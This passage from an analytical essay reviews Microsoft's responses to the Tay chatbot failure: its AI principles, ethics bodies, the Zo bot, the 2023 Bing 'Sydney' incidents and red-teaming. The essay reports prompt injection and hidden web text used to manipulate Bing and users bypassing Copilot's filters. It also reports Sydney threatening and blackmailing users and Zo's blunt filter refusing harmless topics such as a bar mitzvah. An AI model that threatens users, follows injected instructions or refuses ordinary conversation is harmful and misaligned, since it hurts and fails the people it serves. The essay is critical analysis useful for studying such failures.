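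Nadella's remark about empathy is decent but late. He asked engineers to feel for people their product had already hurt, while Quinn wanted them to think about those people when designing it.

### Supporting the team and explaining the failure

Nadella said he had supported the team publicly blamed for Tay and that Microsoft had to take accountability for its AI. A critic could object that these commitments conflict when the company publishes no detailed account of what went wrong, because this protects the team but leaves the public unable to find out what anyone is accountable for.

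Others made some of the same points. New America complained that outsiders could not examine Tay's training material for bias because Microsoft had described it only as "public data", but conceded that releasing such data can threaten people's privacy. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studied news bots at the University of Maryland, said in Popular Science that openness about data and methods might have spared Microsoft some of the backlash. He added that people are behind almost every step of an automated system, so an error can perhaps be traced.

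Nadella's answer, which he gave to USA Today, is that fear stops people from solving the real problem. This is a persuasive reason not to punish the team. Engineers who expect to lose their jobs over a mistake have reason to hide the next one, and the company can't learn from mistakes it doesn't know about.

It is a much weaker reason for silence. Microsoft could have explained which function failed, what its tests had covered and when staff first noticed the tweets without naming an engineer. Some fear would remain, because colleagues would know who had written what, and the story would return to the headlines for a day or two. Those are fairly small harms, and a chief executive who has promised to protect his staff is in a good position to handle them.

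Security was a better reason to say little, at least at first. In March 2016 Microsoft still planned to bring Tay back, and a precise description of the flaw might have helped the next attackers. By February 2017, when the email became public, Zo had replaced Tay, so details of Tay's flaw would have been of little use to anyone unless Zo shared it.

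## What did Microsoft change after Tay, and did it work?

Nadella said in London that Tay had influenced Microsoft's design principles. But he had already judged Tay by a set of principles at Build 2016, a week after the bot's launch. Companies rarely write a developer keynote in a week, so some of those principles probably existed before Tay failed. If he was right about Tay's influence, the failure led Microsoft to change principles it already had. Any such change should be visible in what the company published next and in the chatbots it released, which are better evidence.

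### The Slate essay

Nadella published an essay on AI in the online magazine Slate on 28 June 2016, three months after the shutdown. ASU News' *In the news* (2016) gives its title as "The Partnership of the Future". In the essay, Nadella repeated the three principles from Build. MSPoweruser's *Satya Nadella shares his thoughts on the future of artificial intelligence* quotes the third, that technology must be "inclusive and respectful to everyone". This wording supports the reporters who heard "respectful" at the conference.

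Nadella then proposed six goals for the industry and society to debate:

1. AI must assist humanity and respect human autonomy.
2. It must be transparent, so that people understand how it works and what its rules are.
3. It must make work more efficient without destroying people's dignity.
4. It must protect the privacy of individuals and groups.
5. It must have "algorithmic accountability", so that people can undo harm nobody intended.
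6. It must guard against bias, so that nobody can use it to discriminate.

In *Microsoft’s CEO lays out his 10 Laws of AI*, Boyle (2016) counted four more "musts" for humans: empathy, education, creativity, and judgment and accountability.

Tay doesn't appear in the long extracts from Nadella's essay that MSPoweruser printed, or in The Verge's report on it. Two lines could be about Tay, one saying that AI must "detect new threats and devise appropriate protections as they evolve", and another that designers must plan for "the expected and the unexpected". But both could apply just as well to ordinary computer security as to a chatbot that trolls hijacked.

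The Verge thought the goals were important but full of ambiguity. They are certainly too general to have stopped Tay. A team could have agreed with all six and still launched the bot on 23 March 2016, because none of them covers how to test a product or how many people should get it first. Nadella's second goal, that people should understand how the technology works, is also awkward for Microsoft. When BuzzFeed News had earlier asked how Tay worked, the company replied that this was "part of the special sauce".

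### Aether and the rules that followed

The first internal body was the Aether Committee, whose name stands for AI and ethics in engineering and research. *Aether Committee*, a history on Eric Horvitz's website, says that Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, founded it with the company's president, Brad Smith, in 2016. The history also calls 2017 the committee's first year, the date other accounts give. Aether brought together people from across the company to recommend policies on AI.

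Its most concrete product was a review of "sensitive uses". Under this process, a team must send a planned AI product for special review if its use or misuse has a significant probability of doing any of these things:

- causing someone significant physical or psychological injury
- seriously affecting someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to credit or a job
- restricting someone's human rights, which include dignity and freedom from discrimination

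Under these criteria, Tay would probably have avoided review because its designers meant it to entertain people. The mention of "misuse" could have triggered a review, but only if someone on the team had first imagined strangers using the bot to harass a person. The rule depends on the same foresight that Microsoft lacked in 2016. It does require teams to think about misuse, though, and according to Horvitz's history, reviews have led the company to decline or limit some work for customers.

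Microsoft later added an Office of Responsible AI, which Horvitz's site dates to 2019. The office took over the sensitive-uses reviews. It also worked with Aether's experts to write the Responsible AI Standard, which turns the company's principles into requirements for its development teams. Microsoft has said that the principles it set out in 2016 evolved into the six it published in *The Future Computed*, a 2018 book.

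IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* attributes these changes to Tay. The article calls Tay a wake-up call, treats the Slate essay as the origin of Microsoft's policies and describes the office's rules as safeguards against a repeat. But these are the reporter's words. Natasha Crampton, who runs the office, is quoted at length and never mentions Tay. Horvitz, who was there, doesn't mention it in his history either. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?* traces Aether to Nadella's 2016 conference speech and his essay, which makes Tay at most an indirect cause.

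Microsoft had other reasons to set up an ethics committee in those years. It was selling AI to businesses and governments, and the review criteria mostly concern decisions about credit, employment, housing and criminal justice, which have little to do with an offensive chatbot. But Microsoft may have left Tay out of its official history because the episode was embarrassing, so the omission doesn't prove that Tay had no influence. It's plausible that Tay influenced the decision to set up the committee, but for now that is an assumption.

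The new rules also came slowly. When IT Pro interviewed Crampton, about four years after Tay, Microsoft had been piloting the standard for nearly five months, and she expected it to be in place across the company in 2021. IT Pro also noted that one reason for creating the office was that Aether could only advise.

### Where Microsoft staff did credit Tay

The documented links between Tay and Microsoft's later changes come from people working on chatbots and security. In March 2017, Xuedong Huang, a technical fellow in Microsoft's AI group, told a conference near Seattle that "we learned from what happened" (Wheelwright, 2017, *One year after Tay, Microsoft is still big on bots*). He admitted that the company "didn't do a super, super good job" with Tay but said it was doing much better with Zo.

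In a 2019 interview with the technology site ZDNet, Diana Kelley, then Microsoft's field chief technology officer for cybersecurity, argued that companies should build AI with diverse teams. She said that learning from Tay had been an important part of expanding the team's knowledge. Her remark supports Nadella's claim that the staff learned something, but it doesn't identify a test or a rule that Microsoft introduced as a result.

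Other Microsoft documents come closer to the subject of Tay than the ethics principles do, but they still don't establish a link. In February 2019, Microsoft announced a research paper on securing its AI and spoke of protecting algorithms from "abuse, trolling, and extraction" (Microsoft, 2019). Trolling is an unusual word in a security announcement, and Tay is the obvious Microsoft example. When Microsoft introduced its 2018 guidelines for chatbot developers, it credited lessons from Comic Chat, a graphical chat program from the 1990s, and from "tools such as Cortana and Zo". It left Tay off that list, though Tay would have been the most instructive example. Cheng (2018) did acknowledge in *Microsoft introduces guidelines for developing responsible conversational AI* that the guidelines were a work in progress and that the company had more questions than answers.

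### Zo

Zo came out in December 2016, nine months after Tay, and is the best evidence of what Microsoft changed straight away. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Debuts Another Wise-Cracking Chatbot*, reported that the company was testing it only on the messaging app Kik. This launch was much more cautious, because a bad reply in a private chat reaches one person, who may still publish a screenshot, whereas Tay had posted its replies on Twitter. It roughly matched Nadella's idea in the Quartz interview of starting such a bot away from the open internet, although Microsoft later put Zo on Twitter and other services too.

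Microsoft's other change was to forbid certain subjects. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* found that Zo wouldn't discuss Brexit or Black Lives Matter. When asked whether Hillary Clinton was a crook, it answered that politics was "something you're not supposed to casually discuss". After declining to discuss politics four times, it suggested talking about who invented the first pickle. The reporter also sent it an animated image of Hitler, which Zo ignored only because it couldn't read that type of file.

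These defences had gaps. In July 2017 a BuzzFeed News reporter asked Zo about healthcare, and the bot called the Quran "very violent" in only its fourth message. When the reporter typed just Osama bin Laden's name, Zo offered an opinion on his capture. Microsoft said that such replies were rare and that it had acted to stop them.

Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that it had seen no coordinated attempts to corrupt Zo, and the reporter hadn't dictated the remark or coaxed it out. The remark more likely came from Zo's training material, which Microsoft described as publicly available conversations and some private chats. If so, the case weakens the usual explanation of Tay's failure, that trolls corrupted it. Zo had "the same technological backbone" as Tay, according to BuzzFeed News, though Microsoft called Zo's version more evolved. Such a bot could apparently produce a bigoted sentence without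 trolls, and a company that had prepared only for attacks would have missed it.

Microsoft's explanation of what was wrong with these replies is also odd. It told BuzzFeed News that they wouldn't encourage people to keep talking to Zo, when a more serious problem is that they might offend Muslim teenagers.

The filter caused a different kind of harm when it worked. Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* (2018) describes a writer's periodic tests of Zo over more than a year. When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo sympathised and asked what had happened. When she wrote that she got bullied for being Muslim, it said it didn't want to chat about religion. It rebuffed her for saying that a song had played at her bar mitzvah, but chatted happily about going to church on Sunday. If she kept raising a forbidden subject, Zo left the conversation,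 in one case with "like im better than u bye".

The writer concluded that Zo practised "censorship without context". Her examples support this, because a single flagged word outweighed everything else in the message. Microsoft told her that it used checks and balances to protect Zo "from exploitation" and that the bot had held more than 100 million conversations. A few dozen bad conversations don't establish a failure rate, and the company softened some of the responses after she asked about them. But Zo still fell short of Nadella's own standard of being "inclusive and respectful to everyone", because it welcomed mentions of church and shunned mentions of bar mitzvahs.

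Together the two reports show the limits of filtering by subject. Words such as "Muslim" appear in both abuse and pleas for help, so a strict list also blocks people asking for help. A bot can still say something hateful when the user's message contains no listed word.

Better methods were available. Lauren Kunze, who ran the chatbot company Pandorabots, told Quartz that her firm's bots could remember details within one conversation, but that a human supervisor had to approve anything they learned before they could use it with everyone. Trolls from 4chan had tried several times to corrupt Mitsuku, the company's best-known bot, and failed. Human approval keeps people from teaching a bot abuse, without stopping anyone from mentioning a bar mitzvah. It wouldn't have prevented the remark about the Quran if that came from the original training data.

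Zo was a success by the most basic measure. It ran for more than two and a half years before Microsoft closed it in stages during 2019, with no failure on the scale of Tay's. Microsoft had learned to avoid bad publicity from a chatbot most of the time, partly by making the bot worse for some of the people it was meant to befriend.

### The Bing chatbot of 2023

Microsoft's next famous chatbot failure came from a different technology. On 7 February 2023 the company opened a limited preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine, built on an early version of GPT-4, a large language model from the AI company OpenAI. Such a model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing before release. Microsoft placed hidden instructions at the start of each conversation to tell the model how to behave. These called the chatbot Sydney, an internal code name, and people came to use that name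 for the hostile and emotional persona that users soon met.

Within days the chatbot insisted to one user that the year was still 2022. In a two-hour conversation, it told the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It accused an Associated Press reporter of a murder in the 1990s and told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and ruin him. Marvin von Hagen, who had published its hidden instructions on Twitter, asked what it thought of him. The chatbot searched the web, found his post and called him a threat, adding, "my rules are more important than not harming you".

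Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model and lead it to answer in a tone the company hadn't intended. About ten days after the launch, it limited each conversation to five exchanges and made the chatbot end the conversation when someone asked about its feelings. These limits suited Microsoft's explanation, because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. A strange exchange therefore tends to get stranger, and starting a new conversation removes it from what the model reads. Many users complained that the chatbot had become useless. Microsoft later raised the limit in steps to 30 exchanges.

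Users affected Tay and Sydney differently, though people often mention the two together. By the usual account, people's messages to Tay changed what it later wrote to others. Sydney's users drew out behaviour that the trained model was already capable of, and what one person typed didn't retrain the model for the next. Sydney's problem was therefore not the corpus attack that Nadella described to Quartz. Laptop Mag's *Think Grok is bad?* drew a similar distinction for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and presented the hidden instructions that constrain it as reassuring.

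Microsoft's later Bing chatbot could still be manipulated. A day after its launch, Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got it to reveal its hidden instructions through prompt injection, which means typing text that the model follows in place of its developer's instructions. Later, invisible text on a website brought back the Sydney persona when Bing read the page. These tricks resemble "repeat after me" more than poisoned training data, because in each case the software followed instructions from someone who shouldn't have been able to give them. Bing was also exposed to the public through the web pages it read, though less than Tay had been. Von Hagen's post changed what the chatbot wrote about him without changing the model.

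Microsoft handled some things better than in 2016. It used a waiting list, the chatbot replied to people in private, and the company could restrict the product without withdrawing it when problems arose. But Microsoft had less excuse for not foreseeing those problems. In 2016 it could say that a specific attack had surprised it, whereas this time there was a warning on its own support forum. It had been testing versions of Sydney in India since late 2020, and in November 2022 a user there posted a complaint. According to the post, when the user told the chatbot that they would report its misbehaviour, it replied that nobody would listen to them. Microsoft released a chatbot that behaved the same way less than three months later.

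The process Aether built may have had a chance to catch this. Horvitz writes in his history that groups of Microsoft experts studied a pre-release version of GPT-4 and advised product teams months before the model became generally available. He doesn't say whether the Bing team got that advice before February 2023, or what it was.

### Testing since then

A few weeks after Sydney, reports emerged that Microsoft had dissolved its Ethics & Society team during a round of 10,000 job cuts. UC Today's *Microsoft Axed AI Ethics Team* says the team identified risks in products that used AI, and a chatbot launch needs similar work. The timing was poor because Microsoft was adding technology similar to Sydney's to Word, Excel and its other office software. The company kept its other two responsible AI bodies. ConductAtlas' *Office of Responsible AI and Aether Advisory Committee*, a summary of Microsoft's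 2025 report on responsible AI, says the office sets and enforces internal rules and Aether advises the company's leaders.

The change most relevant to Tay is the AI red team, which Microsoft set up in 2018 to attack its own AI systems and find their weaknesses. In January 2025 the team published *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which argues that attackers often don't need sophisticated mathematics to break an AI system, because simple tricks with ordinary language can work as well. Tay's users had shown this nine years earlier by typing "repeat after me". The paper also argues that automated tools can't replace human testers, and one of its examples is a test of how a chatbot responds to a user in distress. If someone had run that test on Zo with a bullied Muslim teenager in mind, Microsoft could have found the fault before Quartz did.

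Red-teaming improves on the testing that Lee described in 2016, but it doesn't guarantee a safe product, and the team says that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. In February 2024, users found prompts that made Copilot, the renamed Bing chatbot, threaten people and encourage suicide. Microsoft said these users had deliberately bypassed its safety filters and that people using the service as intended wouldn't see such replies. That may well have been true, but the company had said something similar about Tay.
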